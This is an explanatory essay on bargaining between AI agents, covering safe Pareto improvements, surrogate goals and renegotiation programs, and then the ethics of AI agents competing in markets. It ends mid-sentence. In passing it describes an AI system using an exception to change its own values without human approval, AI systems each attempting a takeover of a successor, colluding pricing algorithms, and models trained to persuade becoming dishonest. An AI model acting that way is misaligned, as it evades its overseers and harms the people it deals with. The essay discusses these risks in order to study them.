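The trick works for many other outcomes too. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) restates a theorem that Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004. If the players can reach certain payoffs by each choosing an action, possibly at random, and each player gets at least the amount the other could hold it down to, then some pair of programs sustains those payoffs in equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum amount is 1. So programs can sustain 6 for each player, but they can also sustain 1 for each, or an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects five times out of six, which on average gives A about 9.3 and B exactly 1.

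Commitment therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain. It also turns a game with one obvious improvement into one with a range of improvements, including some that benefit one agent far more than another.

### Disagreement over which improvement to make

In the earlier example with five outcomes, A and B get 1 each unless they agree on something better, and the main candidates are Q (5, 5) and R (8, 4). Suppose A's developer built an agent that maximises the Nash product, and B's developer built one that maximises the lowest payoff. A's agent insists on R and B's agent insists on Q. Both proposals are Pareto improvements, and each follows from a defensible welfare function. If neither agent gives way, they get 1 each, although A would have gained 4 by accepting Q and B would have gained 3 by accepting R.

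Giving each agent a standard of fairness doesn't help if the developers chose different standards. It may make matters worse, since an agent defending a principle could be slower to compromise than one that is only seeking a larger share. An agent that accepts either standard could resolve the conflict, but it would always end up with the outcome it prefers less. If A's agent is known to accept Q, for example, B's agent has no reason to offer R.

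DiGiovanni and colleagues give a smaller example of the same problem, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The principals meet only if both assistants pick the same slot, and otherwise both get 0.

| If both assistants pick | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

If we set slot 3 aside, the first assistant's best choice depends on *p*, its estimate of the chance that the other will give way and choose slot 1. Insisting on slot 1 is worth 3*p* on average and giving way is worth 1 − *p*, so insisting is better whenever *p* is above 1/4. The second assistant can make the same calculation. If each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will give way, both insist and nobody meets, even though each chose correctly given what it believed.

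Reading each other's code doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each assistant expects the other's program to demand its own favourite slot but back down against a program that never does. Each assistant's best reply is then a program that never backs down, so both submit one and they miss each other again.

The ability to make binding commitments can even cause the clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If either takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the total is 120%. Each could promise to back down if they discover a clash, but this promise gives the other a reason to demand more.

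### The desert dispute

Oesterheld and Conitzer's idea is to make such clashes less costly without first settling who gets what. In their main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country decides whether to raise an army, and whether to demand the desert or refrain. These are the payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
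|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries send armies to take the desert, they fight a devastating war. A country with an army can invade one without, so each country is always better off having an army, and only the four outcomes in the top left corner are likely. Among those, each country prefers the one where it demands the desert and the other refrains.

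The two parliaments leave the decision to representatives, Alice and Bob, whose judgement they trust more than their own. The representatives could also be software agents. By default, each parliament tells its representative to do whatever is best for its country. The parliaments don't know what will happen, and they can't work it out from game theory, because the game has several equilibria. In the equilibrium that treats both sides alike, each side demands the desert with probability 1/4 and war has a probability of 1/16, but Alice and Bob don't have to play that equilibrium.

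Now the parliaments change the instructions. They forbid both representatives from raising an army, and each parliament rewards its representative as if both sides making unarmed demands were as bad as a war.

| What the representatives do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Representatives' scores without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
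| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob now face the same numbers as they would have faced with armies, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will act in the same way. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both demand it without them, and the same goes for the other three rows. In those three rows, the countries get what they would have had anyway. In the top row, the two unarmed leaders quarrel instead of going to war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

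Nobody had to predict which row would occur. If each representative would have demanded the desert with probability 1/4, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If Alice and Bob would have avoided war anyway, the change has no effect.

The false scores are needed because banning armies and telling the representatives the true payoffs could leave a country worse off. With the true payoffs, an unarmed country does better to demand the desert whatever the other does (it gets 1 rather than 0 if the other demands it, and 2 rather than 1 if not). Both would always demand it, and each country would get 1. That is fine on average, but if Bob would have backed down in the armed game, Aliceland would have got 2, so disarmament alone makes it worse off in that case. The representatives have to fear the clash as much as before, so that they give way exactly when they would have in the armed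 game.

Each parliament must also make its new instructions conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army and get 5. So each tells its representative to play the new game if the other side has given matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country that gives different instructions then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that these conditional instructions can support any such improvement as an equilibrium, if the default gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit it to.

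### The definition, and what it takes for granted

Write $\Gamma$ for the original game, $\Gamma^s$ for the changed one, and $\Pi(\cdot)$ for whatever outcome the representatives reach in a game. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

$$u_i(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \geq u_i(\Pi(\Gamma)) \quad \text{for every player } i, \text{ with certainty}$$

The improvement is strict if, in addition, at least one player has some chance of doing better. The payoffs $u_i$ on both sides of the comparison are those of the original players, here the two countries. The scores the representatives receive matter only for predicting how they will act.

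This standard is much more demanding than an improvement in expected payoffs, and sometimes it is too demanding. Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a game in which the representatives might always reach either (4, 0) or (0, 4). If the two outcomes are equally likely, each player expects 2. The players could instead order their representatives to take an outcome worth 3 to each. Both would gain in expectation, but whoever would have got 4 loses 1, so the order isn't safe. Since (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both Pareto-optimal, the players can't safely improve on either, and if they insist on safety, each gives up 1 on average. A player who is confident about the odds might reasonably refuse to give that up.

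The case for safety depends on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and that removing such actions doesn't affect their play. The second is that, once those actions are removed, they play equivalent games the same way. Two games are equivalent if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other.

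To show that both assumptions can hold together, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book with one page for every type of game. The representative strikes out the bad actions, finds the page for the game that remains, and does what it recommends. The armed and unarmed versions of the desert dispute share a page. For games that call for random choices, the random numbers are drawn in advance and printed in the book. If Alice instead tossed a fresh coin each time, she might demand the desert in one version and refrain in the other by chance. The probabilities would still match, so both countries would still gain on average, but the guarantee would no longer hold in every case.

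The assumption about equivalent games is the easier one to doubt. As Thomas Schelling pointed out when he introduced focal points, people often settle on an option because of its name or history, so they may treat "send the army" differently from "send the leader" even when the payoffs are the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects the decision ought to be part of the game's description. That preserves the theory, but real disputes are full of context, so fewer pairs of games count as equivalent. A representative built on a language model might well respond to the wording as much as to the payoffs. This could be tested, and it seems wise to do so before relying on the guarantee.

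Oesterheld and Conitzer state in the journal version that the framework also assumes the representatives have no conflicting interests of their own. It therefore leaves out the agency loss that usually worries principals.

### When one side can do it alone

Some safe improvements need only one player to change its instructions, which brings them closer to a rule that a single agent could follow. In another example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two players each deploy a robot, and the robots share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can steal from the resource or use it properly. Robot 2 can control access tightly, which slows both robots down, or leave access free. Each robot also picks one of two projects, and they do better if they pick the same one, but player 1 gains more from project 2 and player 2 gains more from project 1. (The paper's story has these preferences the other way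 round, but these are the ones that fit its payoffs.)

Robot 1 gains by stealing no matter what robot 2 does, so robot 2 controls access tightly, and both players suffer. Player 1 can fix this by forbidding its robot to steal and adjusting the robot's scores so that the choice of project looks exactly as it did before. Robot 2 then has no reason to keep access tight, and the robots choose projects as they would have anyway.

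| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Payoffs with theft and tight control | Payoffs after player 1's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Both players gain at least 1 in every row, and player 2 didn't have to promise anything.

But player 1 could do better for itself by committing its robot to honest work on project 2. Robot 2's best reply is then to join in, so player 1 gets 5 for certain. Player 2 gets 3, which is less than the 4 it would have had if the robots had settled on project 1 by default. A purely selfish player 1 would make this commitment, but one that follows the no-harm rule, with the default as the baseline, would stick to the safe improvement.

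Oesterheld and Conitzer think that selfish players, too, may have reason to hold back from making others worse off. Many people resist when somebody tries to force a worse deal on them, even if resisting hurts them, and a player who deals with others repeatedly may want a reputation for resisting pressure. But nobody benefits from a reputation for resisting changes that leave them better off. This is plausible for people, but whether it holds for AI agents depends on how their developers build them.

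### Fake threats and simulated wars

The unarmed quarrel over the desert is one example of a more general method, in which agents make conflict less harmful but bargain as if it were still as harmful as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI, describes two other versions.

One example is a surrogate goal. Suppose an agent expects a rival to threaten its factory. The agent builds a successor that also cares about something unimportant, such as whether a certain file gets deleted, and that gives in to threats against the file as readily as to threats against the factory. If deleting the file is easier for the rival than wrecking the factory, the rival is better off threatening the file. It extracts as much as before when the threat works. When the threat fails and the rival carries it out, the agent loses the file instead of the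 factory.

The other is a simulated war. The two sides in the earlier example would rather fight over a prize worth 10 than split it, because each is 80% sure of winning. Each expects 6 from a war, after losing 2 in the fighting. If they agree to run a simulation and honour its result, and both trust it to predict the war's outcome accurately, each expects 8. They still disagree about who will win, and one will be disappointed, but both avoid the losses from fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a similar arrangement, a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning a war. The lottery is harder to set up in this case, because the two sides would have to agree on the odds.

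None of this makes the result fair. A country that would have won by force also wins the simulation. Supporters of safe Pareto improvements see this as a strength, because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair and nobody gives up bargaining power by taking part. But the improvements carry over any injustice in what would have happened otherwise, as must any standard that uses the default outcome as its baseline.

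### Promises that others can check

Bobbesia may find it hard to verify that Alice really dreads an unarmed quarrel as much as a war. Checking this in software would take a good understanding of how the agent makes decisions, and with a person or a government it may be impossible. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for safe improvements that rely only on promises an outsider can check afterwards by watching what the players do. A court could enforce such promises, or the players might keep them to protect their reputations.

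One example is a dispute over a sea passage that melting ice has opened up between two countries. Each country can claim just the disputed part or the full passage, including the other's established territory, and can back its claim by sending its navy or making an announcement. If only one country claims the full passage, international outrage gives the other the advantage, so by default both claim just the disputed part. They get 2 each if both make announcements. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, they get −10 each.

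Each country may be hoping for the 5. No single agreement can give both countries 5, because the highest possible total is 7. So they play a "token game" first. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. What they write has no effect by itself, but they have promised in advance to act on the result according to a fixed table, using a public lottery.

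| What the papers say | Payoffs by default | What the countries have promised to do | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 20% chance that both announce partial claims; 40% chance each of (8, −1) and (−1, 8) | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first "navy" | 5, 0 | 2/3 chance of (8, −1), 1/3 chance of (−1, 8) | 5, 2 |
| Only the second "navy" | 0, 5 | 1/3 chance of (8, −1), 2/3 chance of (−1, 8) | 2, 5 |
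| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | Even chance of (2, 2) and (−10, −10) | −4, −4 |

The outcomes worth 8 and −1 arise when both countries claim the full passage and only one of them sends its navy. Every average in the last column equals 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2. The token game is therefore equivalent to the original one, and if the countries play both alike, each does at least as well in every row. (The paper prints −5.5 for the bottom row, which doesn't fit its own formula. An even chance of peace and war gives the −4 that does.)

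The chance of war in the bottom row is deliberate. If writing "navy" on both papers guaranteed peace, "navy" would be much safer to write, and the countries would no longer play as they would have by default. They have no representatives whose scores they could adjust, so the risk of war has to be real.

The players can play the token game themselves, which is its great advantage over the desert scheme. However, it is "safe" in a weaker sense. It protects the players against not knowing how the bargaining will go, but not against the outcome of the lottery. A country that would have had 5 for certain is no worse off on average, but it now has a 1/3 chance of ending up with −1.

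Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study two other kinds of checkable promise. The first is disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether any disarmament would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game. The same is true of the changed instructions in the desert dispute, but a computer can quickly decide whether a suitable token game with lotteries exists. The second kind is the most powerful, and lets all players credibly reveal what they would have done by default and promise to do something else instead. A safe improvement then exists whenever the players could have ended up with an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal, though it is hard for players to prove what they would have done.

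### Would self-interested agents agree?

If all agents adopt a safe improvement, they all do at least as well as they would without it, but each must decide for itself whether to join. An agent may worry that others will bargain harder once they know it is willing to join. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this worry in the setting where programs read each other's code. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments, their players assign probabilities and pick the program with the highest expected payoff.

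The players can use what the paper calls renegotiation programs. Such a program works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, play the default strategy.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same Pareto improvement on that outcome, carry it out. If not, play the default.

If one assistant would have insisted on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, both could propose slot 3 as a replacement, and each would get a payoff of 1 instead of nothing.

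A player never loses by turning its program into a renegotiating one, provided that nobody punishes it for doing so. This means that when no renegotiation takes place, others treat the program just as they would have treated its default. Then either the proposals don't match and nothing changes, or they match and the player does at least as well as before. The proof is short and relies almost entirely on the no-punishment condition.

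The proposals still have to match, so the players could end up bargaining over improvements instead of slots. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from the overlap. They also prove that, under a similar no-punishment condition, the players have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. Here, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each player's lowest payoff across them is 1.

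The first assistant, which is holding out for slot 1, can add slot 3 as a fallback without weakening its position. The second assistant's principal gets 1 from slot 3 but would also get 1 from slot 1, so the fallback doesn't reward the second assistant for holding out. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would be a better fallback, worth 2 to each principal on average, but it would reward the second assistant for holding out, so the first may not want to offer it. The first assistant should also offer slot 3 only to programs that wouldn't otherwise have accepted slot 1, or it may settle for 1 when it could have had 3.

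The guarantee is only a floor, and the floor can be low. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that rational players can end up with no more than this. In the desert dispute, if we count only the outcomes with two armies, the floor is 0 for each country, which is what it would get by backing down and much better than war. But invading a disarmed neighbour is also Pareto-optimal, since no other outcome gives the invader as much as 5. If we count every outcome in the table, the floor therefore drops to −5, and the guarantee is worthless because that is worse than war.

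DiGiovanni acknowledges other weaknesses in the result. It assumes that players commit at the same time, and that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to a different opponent. The no-punishment condition may also fail if agents react to a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses safe improvements at all, instead of studying its program in detail. The paper's algorithm also offers the fallback to any program of the right type, however aggressively it bargains, so the other side risks little by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but according to the agenda, the formal details still need checking. A 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page identifies signalling as another obstacle, since an agent may opt out to look aggressive.

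### Choosing between safe improvements

The desert dispute has only one safe improvement that changes anything, which Oesterheld and Conitzer point out is a lucky feature of the example. Suppose there were a second way to stage an unarmed quarrel, under which Aliceland peacefully takes the desert whenever both sides demand it. Both countries would also prefer this to war, but Aliceland would prefer it to the original proposal and Bobbesia would not, so they would again have to bargain, this time over which proposal to adopt.

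Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whatever safe improvement the other side proposes, unless another safe improvement would be better for everyone. An agent that does this may get the less attractive improvement every time, but it never does worse than the default. Giving way in the original dispute, by contrast, would lose Bobbesia the desert. But the advice fits poorly with an agent whose job is to get its principal the best terms available. If both agents ignore it, they can end up in the war that either proposal would have prevented.

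### Shifting the default

So far we have taken the default as given, but people who expect a safe improvement may change their behaviour beforehand. Suppose Aliceland's parliament can choose its representative and knows that it loses nothing if both sides make unarmed demands. A hawk who always demands the desert gets Aliceland 2 if Bob refrains and 1 if he doesn't. A dove who never demands it gets 1 or 0 in the same cases. The parliament should therefore appoint a hawk, and Bobbesia's parliament should do the same. Alice and Bob were supposed to bargain as if war were still possible, but the parliaments chose them knowing that it wasn't.

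Insurers call this moral hazard. It can ruin the scheme, because a country may refuse to take part if it expects its neighbour to respond with higher demands. If the scheme then fails, two countries that both make aggressive demands face each other with real armies.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might reassure the other side. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but have chosen that figure only because it expected the other side to take part. Otherwise it would have demanded 50%. Which condition matters is an open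 question. The second seems closer to what a wary counterpart would want, but it is much harder to verify because it concerns what the agent would have decided with different expectations.

If foreknowledge independence matters, so does the order in which an agent adopts a surrogate goal and settles its demands. An agent that adopts the goal first still has something to lose when it sets its demands. If its makers fix the demands first, knowing that any threats will target the surrogate goal, they have a strong incentive to ask for too much.

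The default is also an odd baseline. Oesterheld himself has pointed to what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls a "justification gap". A safe improvement is better than playing the original game, however the representatives would have played it, but not necessarily better than everything else the players could do. Aliceland might believe that if it publicly committed to taking the desert by force, Bobbesia would back down. The safe improvement gives Aliceland no reason to drop that plan, because the plan was never the default.

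### Keeping the option open

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This sensible-sounding rule would also stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal during a conflict in which it couldn't reach any humans. The agenda suggests an exception for this case and says the added risk would be minimal. This seems optimistic, because the system itself would have to judge whether the exception applied, and a system that wanted to change its values for other reasons could use the exception as an excuse.

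The agenda also includes plans to test whether current models make rash commitments that would block a safe improvement, or fail to suggest one where it would clearly help. For now the evidence is anecdotal. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the idea, even when given plenty of explanation.

"Safe" here is relative to what would otherwise have happened to the players. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half of the say, and the other demands 80% and backs its demand with a doomsday device. Their safe improvement is to drop the device and have each attempt a takeover instead. Both systems are better off than they would have been, which is all the definition requires. The definition also leaves out anyone who isn't a player. For example, the few people who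 live in the desert between Aliceland and Bobbesia have no payoffs in the table.

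## Competition: when one agent's gain is another's loss

Aliceland and Bobbesia could improve on war because war destroys things that both countries value. In a zero-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to the same total, there is no such waste to avoid. The proof takes two lines:

- If one outcome were a Pareto improvement on another, nobody's payoff would be lower and somebody's would be higher, so the total would be higher.
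- But every outcome has the same total, so no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other, and all of them are Pareto-optimal.

In pure competition, whatever one player wins, somebody else loses. The Pareto criterion therefore can't rank any two outcomes that give the players different payoffs, and the no-harm rule, with the status quo as the baseline, forbids every gain.

A security-level baseline is less strict but gives an odd result. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' security levels add up to the total payoff if they can choose their strategies at random. So an agent that must leave its opponent at least that opponent's security level can never get more than its own. Most chess experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If they are right, a chess program following this rule could never win, however badly its opponent played.

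Nobody wants a chess program that refuses to win, because chess is zero-sum only in its result. People play because they enjoy it, and they accept the risk of losing when they start a game. Similarly, when two agents bid for the same contract, one's gain is the other's loss, but the customer gets a better price.

### A price cut

Suppose two sellers make the same product at a cost of 5 per unit. Each of 100 buyers wants one unit and would pay at least 10 for it. Both sellers charge 10, so they share the buyers equally and each earns 50 × (10 − 5) = 250. Then one seller lets an AI agent set its price, and the agent cuts the price to 8 and takes all the buyers.

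| | Both charge 10 | The agent charges 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's principal earns | 250 | 300 | +50 |
| Rival earns | 250 | 0 | −250 |
| Buyers pay in total | 1,000 | 800 | +200 for the buyers |

The gains and losses cancel out, because the same people get the same product at the same cost of production. But the rival loses, so if we measure harm against the status quo, the no-harm rule forbids the price cut.

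The rule would also forbid a price cut that raised the total. Suppose another 20 people would pay up to 9 each. At a price of 8 they buy too, which adds 20 × 1 = 20 for them and 20 × 3 = 60 for the agent's principal. The total rises by 80, but the rival is still 250 worse off. The agent could offer the discount only to these 20 people and keep charging everyone else 10. The rule would permit this because it is a Pareto improvement, but existing buyers would have good reason to pretend to be new.

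Changing the baseline doesn't help much. If the agent's principal had never gone into business, the rival would have sold to all 100 buyers and earned 500, so under the absence baseline even opening a shop and charging 10 is harmful. The rival's security level is 0, because it can always stop producing. Using the security level as the baseline permits the price cut, but it also permits the agent to sell below cost until the rival closes and then raise the price.

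### Losses that work only through prices

The agent only offered buyers a lower price; it didn't damage the rival's shop or steal its stock. Economists call the rival's loss a pecuniary externality because it happens entirely through the market. By contrast, if a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's washing, the neighbour has to wash it again, and nobody receives what the neighbour loses.

Economists usually leave pecuniary externalities out when they look for inefficiency, because a lower price moves money from sellers to buyers without using anything up. Counting such effects as harm would also make almost any economic activity harmful. For example, someone who buys a house makes houses slightly more expensive for everyone else who is looking, and someone who retrains as a plumber slightly lowers the earnings of other plumbers. But the absence of waste doesn't mean that nobody loses. The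 rival is still 250 worse off, even though the money went to other people.

Sometimes a change in price does cause waste. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when people lack information or some markets are missing, prices affect efficiency as well as who gets what. The market outcome is then usually not Pareto-optimal, even among the outcomes that a government with no better information could achieve. Suppose a trading agent sells a large block of shares and the price falls. Lenders then demand repayment from other investors who borrowed against the same shares, and one investor has to abandon a half-built factory. Whoever bought the shares at the lower price gains, but no one gains the value lost when the factory was abandoned.

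AI agents could speed up such chains of events. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse by reacting to one another. They warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the rest of the economy.

Effects on prices can also benefit other people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model in which AI shoppers don't choose quite what their users would have chosen. These mistakes can shift demand and lower prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes.

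### Losing a fair contest

John Stuart Mill thought that people who lose a fair contest have no ground for complaint. In *On Liberty* (1859), he observes that anyone who wins a place through a competitive examination, or succeeds in an overcrowded profession, benefits from other people's losses and wasted effort. He argues that humanity is better off if people pursue their aims without being held back by this. Society should step in only when somebody wins by fraud, treachery or force, which it is against the general interest to allow.

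By this standard the price cut is acceptable. The rival hoped to keep its customers but had no right to keep them.

Mill's argument depends on the benefits of competition outweighing the losses, so it requires weighing one person's loss against another's gain, which the Pareto criterion avoids. The argument is also weaker when a contest produces little of value. If both sellers spend 100 on advertisements that cancel each other out, each is 100 worse off and the buyers gain nothing, although nobody has cheated.

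Contests between AI agents may also be very unequal. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Someone who can't afford a good assistant may lose a little in every transaction, even if no opponent does anything Mill would condemn. Mill did accept, though, that such conflicts often come from bad social institutions. Even if the losers have no right to complain, it doesn't follow that an agent should take every advantage it can get.

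### Judging the rules and not each move

The philosopher Joseph Heath's market failures approach applies the Pareto standard to the rules of competition rather than to each competitor's moves. He thinks markets are worth having because they tend to produce Pareto-optimal outcomes. Competitors therefore don't have to look after one another's interests, but they may not profit from market failures, where competition stops producing efficient outcomes. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) describes the resulting business ethics as the laws, and the norms beyond the law, needed to preserve efficiency.

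The price cut is allowed because competition on price is how markets are supposed to work, but pollution is not allowed. Suppose the agent lowers its principal's unit cost from 5 to 3 by dumping waste in a river, and the waste costs people downstream 3 per unit. The total cost of each unit has risen from 5 to 6, yet the agent can now undercut its rival, so the market would reward the more wasteful producer. Deception causes a similar failure, since buyers who believe a false claim may pass over the better product.

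A philosopher reviewing Heath's 2014 book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* pointed out that Heath doesn't base these rules on rights, fairness or the greatest happiness. This could appeal to an agent's designers, who would not first have to settle disputes about those principles. But the approach then needs good reasons to believe that competition leads to efficient outcomes.

### The first welfare theorem

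Those reasons come from the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which states that the equilibrium of a competitive market is Pareto-optimal. It assumes that:

- everyone takes prices as given, because nobody is big enough to influence them
- people choose what is best for them among the things they can afford, and would always like a little more of something
- firms maximise their profits
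- everything that affects people's welfare has a price, including quality and any side effects on others

To see why it holds, suppose there were a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium. Write $p$ for the equilibrium prices, $x_i$ for what person $i$ has in equilibrium, and $x'_i$ for what they would have after the improvement. Anyone who prefers their new bundle can't have been able to afford it, or they would have bought it already. Anyone who is indifferent must find that the new bundle costs at least as much as the old one. If it cost less, they could have spent the difference on something that left them better off. Adding everyone up gives

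$$\sum_i p\cdot x'_i > \sum_i p\cdot x_i$$

But profit-maximising firms already produce the combination of goods worth the most at these prices, so the economy can't supply the new bundles and the improvement isn't feasible.

The theorem applies to the outcome of competition and doesn't imply that each step toward it is a Pareto improvement. In the example, both sellers have lost their entire profit by the time the price reaches its competitive level of 5. A designer who wants the benefits of the theorem therefore can't require every price cut to satisfy the no-harm rule.

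Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to search and compare prices with very little effort. This should remove much of the friction in ordinary shopping, which could bring markets closer to the theorem's assumptions. But the theorem also assumes that the person who chooses is the person who benefits, and an AI shopper may act on a poor estimate of what its user wants.

*Post-AGI Economies* puts a limit on the damage. Let $W$ be the user's welfare, $U$ the payoff that the agent maximises, and $D = U - W$ the gap between them, all on one scale. If $z^\dagger$ is the agent's choice and $z^*$ is the affordable option that would be best for the user, then $U(z^\dagger) \geq U(z^*)$, and so

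$$W(z^*) - W(z^\dagger) \leq D(z^\dagger) - D(z^*) \leq 2\max|D|$$

If the agent's valuation of every option is within £5 of the user's, for example, the user loses at most £10.

Many such errors can also distort prices for everybody, so that prices no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh explain that the errors cancel out in a large market if they are independent and average zero. Those conditions seem unlikely to hold when millions of shoppers use the same few models, which may all favour the same marketplace or be vulnerable to the same trick.

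Another weak point is that a company's AI system might change what people want, through flattery or by controlling what they see. *Post-AGI Economies* treats this as an unpriced externality. A further one is that AI could make convincing certificates of quality so cheap to produce that buyers can't distinguish genuine goods from fakes, and both sell at the same price. Hadfield and Koh add that pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, so sellers may not take prices as given either.

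An extreme failure occurs in a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't tell ordinary machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over. In every stable equilibrium, the whole economy consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is simple and isn't a forecast, but it shows how badly market competition can serve people when buyers can't tell what they are buying.

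### Markets that don't meet the conditions

No real market satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, and this is the main difficulty for Heath. *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* (Steinberg 2017) concludes that Heath's approach doesn't apply to the real world. The unmet assumptions matter because, as Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956, when one condition for efficiency fails and nobody can repair it, satisfying the others may make things worse. Suppose a monopolist pollutes a river. It keeps its price high by producing less than a competitive firm would, so it also pollutes less. If its agent stopped exploiting the monopoly but couldn't reduce the pollution per unit, output and pollution would both rise, and the people downstream might lose more than the customers gained.

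*What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that in imperfect markets, Heath's approach demands too much if the aim is to reach efficiency, and too little if we give up that aim. The paper also argues that the approach would allow serious harm even in a perfect market. If the rival in the pricing example is a family shop with no savings, the family may lose its home because of a legitimate price cut.

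Heath could reply that a market still works better when sellers don't lie or pollute, even if it never becomes fully efficient. That seems right for most cases of fraud and pollution. It is less convincing for subtler advantages. When an agent guesses that a customer is in a hurry, for example, it is hard to say whether the agent is exploiting a market failure or just bargaining well.

Somebody also has to write the rules, and AI agents may find new ways to profit before legislators can respond. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often can't supervise them as they act and have to set up safeguards beforehand. The alternatives to legislators all have interests of their own. A principal who writes the rules gains from leaving some out, and a developer who writes strict ones risks losing customers to less scrupulous competitors. An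 online marketplace can see which sellers keep their promises and can change its rules quickly, but it may earn a commission on every sale, including the dishonest ones. An agent that decides for itself what counts as a market failure will have to judge its own principal's conduct.

### What a competitor is entitled to

Measuring harm against a baseline of entitlements would also make the no-harm rule compatible with competition. After the price cut, the rival still has everything it was entitled to, including its shop, its stock and the money in its till. It was never entitled to its customers, who were free to leave. Theft, fraud and pollution still count as harm, because people are entitled to their property, to honest dealing and to clean water.

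Counting a loss as harm only when it violates someone's entitlements fits how most people talk about competition, and it leaves the agent free to respond when a rival cuts its price. It also doesn't require the agent to know whether the market as a whole is efficient. But it protects people only as well as existing entitlements do. If the law gives downstream residents no claim to clean water, an agent may pollute the river without harming anyone in this sense.

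Entitlements are also unclear in new situations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI companies' web crawlers, which competed so aggressively to download training data from small code-hosting sites that they accidentally knocked some offline. Anyone may visit a public website, but it isn't obvious how many visits per second that allows. We could settle this by asking which rule would work best for everyone, but then the entitlements would rest on the kind of argument Mill and Heath use and would no longer be an alternative to it.

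### Training models to win

All these replies require agents to compete honestly, so it matters whether competition makes them dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini commented on them and chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

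El and Zou then compared trained and untrained models on new items. The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of the contests. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content, with these results (the two figures after training are for the two methods):

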